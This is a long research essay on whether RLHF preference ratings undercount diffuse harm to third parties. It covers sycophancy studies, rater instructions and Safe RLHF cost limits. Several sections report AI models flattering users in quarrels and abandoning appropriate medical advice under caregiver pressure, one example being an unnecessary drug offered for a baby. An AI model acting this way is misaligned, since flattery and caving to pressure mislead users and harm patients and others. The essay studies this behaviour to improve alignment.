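*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). Most requests fell in between. AI models labelled the harms and values involved in each request, and the researchers checked which labels went with higher ratings.

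Requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. Those labeled as involving psychological harm, social harm, or cultural diversity and inclusion got lower ratings. The researchers conclude that people weigh immediate, tangible dangers more heavily than abstract or institutional ones. This conclusion fits the hypothesis, since longer waits at a clinic are an institutional harm.

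These results only loosely fit the idea that raters undercount harm to third parties, though. Raters may have given social harms lower scores because those harms were milder. The researchers did not vary how many people a request would hurt, and self-harm falls on the asker, not on a third party. All the labels and each request's intended level of harm together explained only about 27% of the variation in ratings.

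The wording of requests also affected how raters responded. Ghafouri and colleagues point to two requests in the set that sought the same dangerous information about tampering with a reactor and differed only in their technical terms, yet raters responded to them differently. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of harm may therefore come from how the requests were worded.

### Siding with the user in a quarrel

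There is much better evidence on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the problematic actions in a separate set of statements, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

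Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that Reddit users are unusually argumentative, which would make any AI model look agreeable. But Cheng and colleagues had already checked their results against other baselines, such as the judgements of online crowdworkers, and the results held up. The critics' own experiment also supports those results. In live conversations about a donation, 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the user was doing, compared with 47% of human advisers. A more serious limitation is that the tests were run between March and August 2025, according to a preprint of the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues from that year, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

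These figures describe the models' replies. To find out how people judge such replies, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

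The table shows how ratings and intentions differed between people who got approval and people who got disapproval. Quality is measured in points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to repair the relationship combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Willingness to repair |
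|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +0.64 | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +0.90 | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | −10% |

So people preferred the replies that made them less willing to put things right. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving AI reply, compared with 50% after an approving one.

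Training can magnify the effect of a half-point difference on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59 times in 100. Under the assumptions used earlier for the clinic example, a majority of that size was enough for a trained assistant to give the favoured answer 97% of the time.

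That calculation treats separate ratings as votes in a pairwise comparison, and people might choose differently if they saw both replies together. The replies were also extreme. No participant read one that helped the user while gently raising the other person's side, as response B does for the patients. Every participant either was the asker or imagined being the asker, and a contractor with no part in the quarrel might enjoy the approval less.

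A later experiment added a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then pick one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

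The approving replies in Cheng's experiments were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This could make the problem worse in ordinary rating work, because such replies give raters little reminder that anyone else is involved.

The timing of ratings may also hide harm. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that ratings given straight after a response miss effects that build up later. They present no new data, but they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made the doctors more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. That harm fell on the users and their profession. Raters comparing two responses have the same difficulty with harm to third parties, because they vote before anyone has acted on either response.

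### When a caregiver wants the wrong treatment

Users who ask about a quarrel want approval for their own conduct, but people who ask for medical advice are often asking about someone else, who will live with the result. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested AI models in this medical situation in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, using a set of 450 cases called CareDistance. The cases are split equally among parents asking about a child, adults asking about an older parent, and owners asking about an animal.

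Each case has a recommended course of action, based on clinical guidelines or professional reference material, and an inferior alternative. For up to five turns, one AI model played the caregiver, who either asked neutral questions or pressed for the inferior option. Another AI model judged the advice. The table covers only cases in which the tested model's first reply to a neutral question gave appropriate advice, and shows the percentage in which the model gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn.

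| Model | Caregiver asks neutrally | Caregiver presses for the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8 | 74.9 |

In the cases that both conditions share, pressure raised the rate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug while listing the clinical objections to it.

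When a caregiver wanted the inferior option, every model except Qwen 3 8B gave inappropriate advice in at most 8.1% of its opening replies. After a single follow-up message, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 7.1% to 42.0%. A rater who saw only the opening replies would have missed most of the inappropriate advice.

The AI judge's ratings may exaggerate the effect. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In the subset that allowed a comparison, pressure raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 points in the trainees' ratings, compared with 46.7 points in the AI judge's.

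The key comparison for third parties uses 112 eldercare cases in which the older person could plausibly have asked for advice directly. Mishra and colleagues had either the patient or the patient's adult child press for the same inferior option. Inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 points when the patient asked and by 33.4 points when the child did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% CI −8.3 to 4.5).

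If models gave way because an absent patient counts for less, they should have given way more readily to the patient's child than to the patient. On average they did not, though the interval allows for a modest difference in either direction. Models arguably should resist the child more, because people are entitled to take risks with their own health that others are not entitled to take for them. The models showed little sign of drawing this distinction. When a caregiver pressed for the inferior option, they asked what the patient wanted, or suggested finding out, in only 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and 17.5% of the final replies where it had stayed appropriate.

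Reminding the models of the patient helped only somewhat. In the cases about children, the researchers added an instruction to put appropriate care first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. When caregivers also argued from emotion, authority or practical difficulty, the rate of inappropriate advice fell by 7.7 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 32.4%, and by 14.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5, to 42.1%.

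These results describe how finished models behave. Human ratings are only one part of their training, so CareDistance can't show whether raters taught them to give way.

### Giving to distant strangers

The victims in these studies are mostly people or animals that the user knows and describes, but the third parties in Maier's donation experiment were far away and participants knew nothing about them individually. The experiment had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others talked to GPT-5.5, talked to another participant or received no advice, and then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

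When the researchers put the decision to GPT-5.5 directly, it gave the whole £97 to the charity in all 20 queries, even when they cast it as an adviser. When it talked with a real person and named an amount, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the views of the person it was advising.

So a model can favour distant strangers when it answers alone but become much less generous to them when it advises a user. This resembles the CareDistance result, but it is harder to call a failure, because people may reasonably keep some of a prize. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

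Participants rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher in quality than human advice. The AI and human advisers recommended about the same amount, so this preference is weak evidence of how much participants cared about people at risk of malaria. Participants may have preferred the AI's advice because it was about eight times as long and gave reasons for its recommendations more often.

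### Before and after preference training

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) examined what ratings do to a model by testing four models before and after training on them. The models are now very out of date, and the largest had about 7 billion parameters. The training used roughly 100,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected in 2022. The models first learned to imitate the responses that raters had chosen, then learned from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses through either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

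One test asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups. Before training, they agreed with fewer than 40% of the statements, and afterwards with more than 80%. Averaged across models and methods, agreement rose by 150%. Stereotypes can harm many people outside the conversation, so of all the tests, this one comes closest to covering diffuse harm. But it measures only how often a model agrees, not how much anyone suffers or whether the model's answers depend on how many people a stereotype affects.

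It is also unclear how much the raters' choices contributed to the increase. Most of it came while the models were imitating chosen responses, before they learned from the rejected ones. Raters had picked the chosen responses, but imitating any responses to chat requests might have had the same effect. A comparison model trained on the rejected responses would have helped settle this. The researchers suspect that the data, especially the part about helpfulness, made the models more likely to agree with whatever a user claims.

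Leaks of private information rose by 12% on average, mainly in the later stage, when the models learned from the contrast between responses. This doesn't clearly show harm to third parties, because the test involved only one user. The user told the model something private and stressed that it must stay private, and the model then received a direct request to reveal it. A model that fails this test is mostly following the latest request over an earlier one.

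The same training improved the models' moral judgement. Before it, they failed to recognise 57% of 983 plainly immoral actions as wrong, and afterwards they failed on 38% to 40%. So although the models became more willing to agree with a prejudiced statement, the ratings didn't make them generally indifferent to other people.

### Deference to the asker

Deference to the user is a simpler explanation than distance or anonymity for the results from Cheng's and Mishra's teams. People like to hear that they are right, and models often tell them so. Distance and anonymity fit the results poorly because the wronged person was typically a relative, a housemate or a friend, and the patient was a particular child, parent or pet whose medical history the model had been given. Models still sided with the user, and in Cheng's experiments people gave higher ratings to replies that did so.

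At least one case in Cheng's data has no specific victim. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a user had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable". The harm is spread across everybody who visits the park. But a single example can't show whether models treat a crowd of strangers worse than they treat a housemate.

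The victim's absence might still matter even when distance and anonymity do not, because an absent housemate can't correct the user's account, however detailed it is. But the eldercare comparison suggests that models defer to users even when no victim is absent. They deferred about as much when the patients were asking for themselves and would bear the consequences.

In the clinic example, deference could add to any neglect of numbers. Suppose a rater gives response A a bonus of b units because it does what the asker wants. Then

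felt advantage of A = 1 + b − 0.01 × 500^a

A rater who counts every patient in full (a = 1) would choose A only if b were above 4, that is, if they valued deference at more than four times the asker's actual gain. If a is 0.8, a b of 0.45 is enough, so evidence that raters value deference is not evidence against number neglect.

But the asker in the clinic example never says that they want A. They ask how to be seen sooner, and both responses answer that question. This difference mattered a great deal in CareDistance, where the models gave in to a particular bad request rather than favouring caregivers in general. When caregivers asked a neutral question, every model except Qwen 3 8B gave appropriate advice in at least 88% of first replies. When caregivers insisted on the recommended treatment, the models' advice went wrong about as often as in neutral conversations.

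This kind of deference should cause more trouble when someone writes that they plan to book three clinics and asks which two to cancel than when they simply ask for advice. But the clinic asker who only wants advice still stands to gain from A, and CareDistance did not test cases where the asker would gain from something they hadn't requested. If raters still prefer A when the asker has expressed no wish for it, the cause may be the wording of the question, a failure to notice the patients, or the way raters weigh them.

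## Can better instructions to raters correct the bias?

If raters choose response A in the clinic example because the company asked which response is more useful, a different question might be enough to change their choices. If they overlook the other patients, or notice them but don't add up their losses, the instructions have to change how they think, which is harder. Psychologists have tried several ways to do this with donors, but nobody appears to have published a similar test with people who rate AI responses.

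### What have companies told raters?

The most detailed public instructions come from the 2022 InstructGPT paper, in which Ouyang and colleagues reprint what OpenAI's contractors read before evaluating the finished models. The definition of harm covers people, property, the environment and "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing". Clinic appointments are arguably such a resource, so the definition covers the 500 patients. But the examples that follow deal with unkind, abusive, sexual or violent language, bad advice and illegal activity, and none involves the environment or an institution.

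OpenAI told these raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. Raters could still prefer an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as legal or medical advice. A rater could easily apply this exception to response A, because each patient loses very little and advice on booking isn't quite medical advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested raters ask which output they would rather receive if they were the customer. This question puts the rater in the asker's place, where the asker's gain feels closer than the patients' loss.

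These instructions also came too late to shape the model, because the raters who followed them were only grading the result. OpenAI told the contractors who labelled the training data to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion. Ouyang and colleagues were considering a different order of priorities for training, but they worried that a model might then refuse innocuous requests. Contractors could mark two outputs as tied, but the team dropped ties before training. A tie from a rater torn between the asker and the patients therefore had no effect on the model.

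Anthropic gave its raters much less guidance in 2022, when it let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In a paper reprinted in HackerNoon's *helpful and harmless ai alignment training improves performance*, the team wrote that it wanted to evaluate its training techniques, not define these words. Chalkidis adds that the team hoped for diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd". This freedom allows raters to consider the patients but doesn't prompt them to. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the workers who judged harmlessness also wrote requests designed to provoke harmful responses. Someone who wants to see a specialist sooner is unlikely to write such a request.

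Much less is public about newer models, but researchers and suppliers of raters have published some instructions. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers told participants to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. This instruction suits a project about how people's preferences differ, but gives participants no particular reason to consider anyone else.

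Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated template from a company that supplies raters, ranks helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order". It defines harm as harm to people and doesn't mention institutions or the environment. In one version of the task, the rater also writes the request, and a helpful response is one that solves the rater's own problem. The template does ask raters to explain any trade-off in writing, which could at least show whether they considered third parties.

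None of these instructions asks how many people a response would affect.

### Does it help to warn people about the bias?

The simplest remedy is to tell raters that people tend to neglect large groups of strangers. Small and colleagues tried something similar with donors, teaching some of them that people give more to an identified victim than to victims described by statistics. These donors gave less to an identified child but no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell.

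*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) describes a 2022 study with a similar result. Encouraging people to deliberate reduced their gifts to a single victim without increasing their gifts to a group. In both studies, donors became more consistent because they gave less to the one person they had favoured. But Maier and colleagues found no difference in giving between the two kinds of victim when they repeated the original comparison, so many donors may have no such bias to correct.

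A warning might affect raters in the same way. Suppose that, after reading it, they count only half of the asker's gain but feel no more concern for the patients. With a group-size exponent of 0.5, response A's felt advantage falls from 0.78 to 0.28 and its share of the votes falls from 68% to 57%, so A still wins. The raters would also care less about whether a response is useful, so their votes would be less informative on the many requests that affect only the asker.

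### Does it help to list harms and benefits?

Another approach is to have people write down the consequences before they decide. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 200 people, who each considered one of ten possible uses of AI, such as an AI lawyer or lifestyle coach. Participants first said whether the technology should be developed, whether they would use it and how confident they were.

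They then described the benefits of developing it, the harm it could do through misuse or failure, and the benefits and harms of not developing it. Each time, they named the groups that would be most affected and rated the size of the effect on a nine-point scale. When they answered the original questions again, their answers had hardly changed.

The main exception was the lifestyle coach. Twenty people considered it, and support for developing it fell as much as if four of them had switched from yes to no. With ten uses and several measures, a result like this could easily be due to chance.

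The exercise might still help raters more than it helped these participants. The participants answered the same question twice within a few minutes and may have wanted to appear consistent, whereas a rater would list the consequences before voting. Many participants also seem to have considered other people without being asked. Mun and colleagues asked 197 people in the main survey what would change their minds about a technology, and about 42% of the answers mentioned effects on society, such as lawyers losing their jobs. A rater comparing two short pieces of advice about appointments is less likely to think about society unprompted.

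Mun and colleagues did not ask how many people each harm would affect. A rater could name "other patients" as the group harmed and call the harm slight whether it affected five patients or 500.

### Asking about one person first

A technique called "unit asking" makes people respond more to the number of people who need help. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues introduced it in 2013 as a way to raise donations. They asked people how much they would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help the whole group. People who had named a sum for one child felt some pressure to name a larger one for the group.

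Moche and colleagues tested this in several experiments with Americans recruited online. In one, 984 people imagined an email from a kindergarten collecting money for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who first considered one child offered an average of $90 for the group, compared with $47 from the others. The same technique raised offers for children with cancer from $42 to $79. All the donations were imaginary, but Hsee's team had also found the effect with real money.

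The most relevant experiment varied the size of the group. Among 1,979 people, those asked only about the whole group offered an average of $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200. Those who first considered one child or five, a method called unit asking, offered $63 and $204. A tenfold increase in the number of children multiplied the average offer by 1.9 without unit asking and by 3.2 with it, which corresponds to group-size exponents of about 0.28 and 0.51.

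Participants who were asked only about the group of children probably did respond to its size, though far less than proportionally. Moche and colleagues report that the rise from $39 to $75 was not statistically significant and conclude that these participants were insensitive to the group's size, but their test pooled the variation in all the groups of participants, including one in which a few enormous offers pushed the standard deviation to $931. Judged by the variation in the two groups being compared, and assuming they were roughly equal in size, a $36 rise would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The enormous offers also make the 0.51 figure imprecise.

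The number of children people considered first also affected their answers. Those who started with five later offered an average of $174 for the group, compared with $93 for those who started with one. Without unit asking, it made no difference whether the appeal showed one child or five. In another experiment, people offered more if they had just rated their feelings about the children. Participants seem to have based their answers partly on what they had just been asked, so a company that added such questions could unintentionally raise or lower ratings.

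Unit asking could backfire when a harm is spread thinly over many people. A present for one child is worth a noticeable sum, which people scale up for a group. But each patient in the clinic example loses only a hundredth of a unit, and a rater who is asked how bad that is may well answer "not bad at all". If that answer counts as zero, multiplying it by 500 still gives zero. It would be safer to ask for a quantity, such as how many extra hours one patient would wait. If the answer were one hour, 500 patients would wait 500 hours in total, which the rater couldn't easily treat as nothing.

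### Comparing groups and changing places

People also pay more attention to numbers when they can compare groups, as the polar bear experiment suggested. Moche and colleagues cite similar work by Kogut and Ritov, along with evidence that people rely less on feelings when they see options together.

Raters compare two responses without being told how many patients each would affect. A company could tell them, for example, that response A would make about 500 people wait longer and response B would not. That would help raters who hadn't noticed the patients. It might do less for raters who neglect numbers, because they would have no smaller group to compare with the 500. A better comparison would show the same pair twice, once with five patients affected and once with 500. A rater who chose A both times would then have to accept that the additional 495 patients hadn't changed their choice.

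The table shows how the clinic vote might change if raters responded to numbers as donors did under different conditions. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation of votes for A.

| How donors learned the size of the group | Group-size exponent | Predicted share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| They saw one group | 0.28 | 72% |
| They considered one or five children first, then the group | 0.51 | 68% |
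| They made choices for several group sizes (Andreoni's gifts) | 0.68 | 58% |
| They saw two groups side by side (Meier's polar bears) | 1 | 1.8% |

The exponents come from gifts to different causes, so the table is only a rough guide. But it suggests that making raters somewhat more sensitive to numbers may not be enough. B wins only if the exponent exceeds 0.74, and only the polar bear experiment, which compared two sizes, reached that level.

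A more ambitious approach is to have raters imagine that they could turn out to be anyone the decision affects. Philosophers call this veil-of-ignorance reasoning. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported that people who first reasoned this way were more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall. The dilemmas in their studies involved serious harm and small groups, so the result may not extend to slight harm spread over hundreds of people.

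In the clinic example, a rater behind the veil has one chance in 501 of being the asker and gaining 1 unit, and 500 chances in 501 of being a patient and losing 0.01. On average, the rater loses 0.008 units if the asker follows A. This method spares raters from having to imagine a crowd, because the number of patients determines their chance of being one. However, it also makes A resemble a lottery ticket, with a likely small loss and a small chance of a much larger gain. The ticket returns only about 20p for every £1 spent, but people often buy lottery tickets with poor odds, so raters might still favour A.

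The Munich games are another reason for caution, because participants chose before they knew their roles and still neglected the number of payers. Not knowing their role was evidently not enough to prevent this, though nobody had told them to take that uncertainty into account.

### An instruction for the clinic example

No single technique deals with all four reasons a rater might choose A, but one instruction could combine several of them. Before voting, raters would answer these questions about each response:

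1. If the asker followed this advice, who else would it affect?
2. How much would it affect one of these people? Use a concrete measure, such as hours, money or risk of injury.
3. About how many people would it affect this much? Give a lowest and a highest plausible number.
4. What is the total effect on these people, and how does it compare with what the asker gains?

The instruction would end: "Choose the response that is better overall for everyone affected. Count an hour lost by a stranger the same as an hour lost by the asker."

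The final request to consider everyone replaces the question about usefulness, so it should change the votes of raters who chose A only because they were following instructions. This is probably the most reliable part, since it doesn't require raters to overcome a habit of thought. A company could add it at almost no cost.

Asking raters who else is affected helps those who haven't noticed the patients. Some still won't think of them, because they don't know that clinics struggle to fill slots cancelled late, and the question doesn't give them that information.

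To counter number neglect, the instruction requires raters to write down the effect on one person and the number of people separately, then multiply them. This borrows from unit asking, but raters calculate the total instead of judging it by feel. A rater who writes "one hour" and "500 people" has to write "500 hours" next, whatever their group-size exponent. They may still ignore the total when they vote.

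The instruction helps least with distance. Telling people to count strangers equally doesn't make them feel closer, and small changes of wording, such as writing "500 individual patients" instead of "the waiting list", may not help much either. In *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, Garinther (2021) tested descriptions that emphasised a group's members over the group itself. Students felt more sympathy for "15 individuals who work for a small accounting company" than for a company made up of 15 people. But when the group consisted of refugees, the change of wording increased neither donations nor motivation to help. Distance matters less once raters have worked out the total, because A would then seem better only if they gave each patient less than a fifth of the weight they gave the asker.

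### What would it cost?

If a comparison normally takes four minutes and answering the questions adds two, the same budget pays for a third fewer comparisons. Raters could save much of this time by stopping after the first question whenever a response affects no third party. In one set of requests that OpenAI's contractors labelled for InstructGPT, only 3.9% asked for advice. This suggests that many comparisons would need only the first question, although the figure is old, comes from business customers and developers, and leaves out other requests that can affect third parties, such as writing an advertisement.

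The answers would also involve guesswork. In the clinic example, A is worse only if it affects more than 100 patients. Suppose raters' guesses centre on the true figure of 500, and two thirds of them fall between 100 and 2,500. Even with guesses this rough, about 84% of raters will correctly choose B if they all judge the loss to each patient correctly and vote according to their totals.

But it depends on the guesses being right on average. If they centred on 50 patients with the same relative spread, A would win about 67% of the votes, and hiring more raters would not help. Clinic staff could supply better figures, but a company can't find an expert for every request.

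The instruction's effect on disagreement is harder to predict. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the clinic example, if 73% of raters prefer A, two randomly chosen raters agree 61% of the time. Agreement would rise to 73% if the instruction led 84% to prefer B, but fall to 50% if it left raters evenly split. Some raters might also reject the arithmetic on principle, as Voorhoeve might if the asker were seriously ill.

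This could be a problem if a company treats disagreement as poor work. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. If a company's reference answers came from people who had considered only the person asking, such a check would screen out the raters who followed the new instruction best. The company would first have to apply the same questions to those reference answers.

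Even a perfect instruction can't help if both responses give the same bad advice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that language models tend to produce such similar responses that people's differing preferences are hard to learn from them with standard training methods. If both responses tell the asker to book several clinics and cancel late, a rater who has considered all 500 patients still has to choose one of the responses. The researchers reduced the problem by prompting a model to produce deliberately different responses. A company could likewise request at least one response that gets the asker seen sooner without making other patients wait longer.

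## Can separate harmlessness labels correct it?

Under the instruction proposed for the clinic example, one rater weighs the asker's gain against everyone else's loss. A company can instead collect two judgements, one of how helpful a response is and one of how harmful, and combine them during training. The second, called a harmlessness label, records harm to third parties separately from the response's helpfulness, provided it covers the kind of harm they suffer.

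### Why split the judgement?

A single vote doesn't show how a rater weighed usefulness against fairness. If 60 of 100 raters choose response A, the company can't tell whether the other 40 found A less useful or thought it unfair to the patients. The company also can't change how much each consideration counts later, because each rater has already weighed them privately.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of someone who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, and the other refuses and warns of the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so a rater who must pick one has to decide which quality matters more. Dai and colleagues argue that this tension confuses crowdworkers. If raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the developer decides how to weigh them.

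Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict sharply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward models trained mainly on one quality were much worse than chance at predicting judgements of the other, probably because raters who want help favour the response that complies, while raters looking for harm favour the one that refuses.

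### Two sets of comparisons, one score

Bai's team, at Anthropic, gave crowdworkers two tasks. In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help with things like editing a document or discussing a plan, and picked the better of two responses at each turn. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. These conversations therefore tended to get worse, which the researchers concede is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

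The team trained one reward model on both sets and then trained an assistant on its scores. Assistants trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful responses. Those trained on both sets were still very helpful and much less harmful. Larger reward models also performed better when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, and their performance depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data.

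This design works for requests like the bank robbery, but it helps little with the clinic example because each request gets only one of the two judgements. The clinic request belongs in the helpfulness task, where nobody separately judges how harmful the responses are, so a reward model can learn to distinguish dangerous requests from ordinary ones without learning to weigh the harm in an ordinary one.

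### A limit on expected cost

Dai's team at Peking University asked crowdworkers to label each response in a pair as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers then ranked the two responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, in the usual way. The harmlessness data train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. It learns from the rankings which response is worse, and from the yes-or-no labels where to put zero. Training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0. This gives

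P(a rater labels the response harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A response that 88% of raters would call harmful has a cost of about 2, and one that 12% would call harmful has a cost of about −2.

Ideally, no response would cost more than zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem compactly:

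maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E means the average over requests and the assistant's responses to them, and d is the limit. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for problems of this kind, turns the limit into a penalty:

L = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The multiplier λ is the number of points of reward that one point of cost cancels out. Training alternates between changing the assistant to increase L and adjusting λ. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, so each point of cost cancels out more reward, and when it is below the limit, λ falls towards zero.

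*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, gives a rule for adjusting λ. The logarithm of λ changes by a learning rate times λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. If λ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, an average cost 0.5 above the limit raises λ to about 1.05, and one 0.5 below it lowers λ to about 0.95. The developer therefore chooses how much harm to tolerate on average, and training adjusts λ to meet that limit.

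Three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B, a small and now very old model, both more helpful and more harmless in human evaluations. But the method limits the average harmfulness of responses, so mild responses can offset harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet even this average limit.

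Researchers have since tried to enforce the limit more reliably. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the model to meet the limit with high probability and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes. All these methods depend on a cost score, so they can't protect the patients if that score leaves them out.

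### What counts as harm?

The 14 categories come from *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset whose labelling method Dai's team followed. They include violence, hate speech, child abuse, self-harm, theft and violations of privacy. The category closest to the clinic example is "non-violent unethical behaviour", where a strict rater might put late cancellations.

Many diffuse harms don't fit even that category. An assistant might help someone apply for 300 jobs at once, which burdens employers and other applicants. It might draft a letter opposing new homes near the user's house, which could raise rents for people who never see the letter. Both requests are lawful and often reasonable.

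The absolute prohibitions in Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude cover things like weapons of mass destruction, attacks on power grids and financial systems, and child sexual abuse material. Several of these rules protect very large numbers of people, but only from harm that is severe for each person.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) sorted the crowdworkers' provocations in Bai's harmlessness data into ten topics: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs and irrelevant requests. None of these topics covers small losses spread over many people. One crowdworker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. The data contain no labels for severity, so training gives both kinds of request equal weight.

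The auditors then read about 4,200 of the responses labelled the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, because the model had refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to answer, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. These figures depend on the auditors' judgement, but they suggest that a model could learn from this dataset that failing to answer is safe. Even the acceptable responses would be poor examples for the clinic, where the asker needs useful advice that does less harm.

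### The clinic example under a harm label

Response A does 0.01 units of harm to each patient. A rater who must label it safe or unsafe will almost certainly choose "safe", whether it affects 5 patients, 500 or 50,000. Its cost score will then be well below zero. Giving this advice more often could lower the assistant's average cost score and leave more room under the limit for harmful responses to other requests.

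The harmlessness ranking is more promising. Raters only have to say which response is more harmful, not weigh the patients' loss against the asker's gain, so even a slight loss can decide the answer. Anyone who notices the patients should pick A as more harmful. But they should also pick A when there are only 5 patients, who together lose 0.05 units while the asker gains 1, even though A is then the better response overall.

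Putting a high weight, λ, on harm can't solve this problem. Suppose raters have a group-size exponent of 0.5 and the cost model reproduces the loss they feel. With 500 patients, that loss is 0.22, so λ must exceed about 4.5 for B to be chosen. If the developer tightened the limit until λ reached 10, the choice would switch from A to B at 100 patients, which is the right number. But harm to one person needs no such correction. With λ at 10, a loss of 0.2 units to a single person would count as 2 and outweigh a gain of 1 to the asker, so the assistant would be far too cautious about harm to individuals.

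A better label would record both the size of the harm and the number of people it affects. The table shows what different labels would record about response A:

| Label | 5 patients affected | 500 patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response harmful? | No | No |
| Which response is more harmful? | A | A |
| How badly does it harm each person? | Very slightly | Very slightly |
| Loss per person × number of people | 0.05 units | 5 units |

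Only the last label distinguishes the case where A is better from the case where B is. *Safe RLHF-V* already sorts responses by level of harm, so graded labels are practical, but a grade that leaves out the number of people harmed is the same in both cases.

A headcount would make the cost model harder to train, because totals could range from a fraction of a unit to many millions, and a few enormous cases would dominate. Training on the logarithm of the total would help, but the developer would have to convert the scores back before applying the multiplier. Otherwise, going from 5 patients to 500 would add as much to the penalty as going from 500 to 50,000, so the formula would also give too little weight to the number of people harmed.

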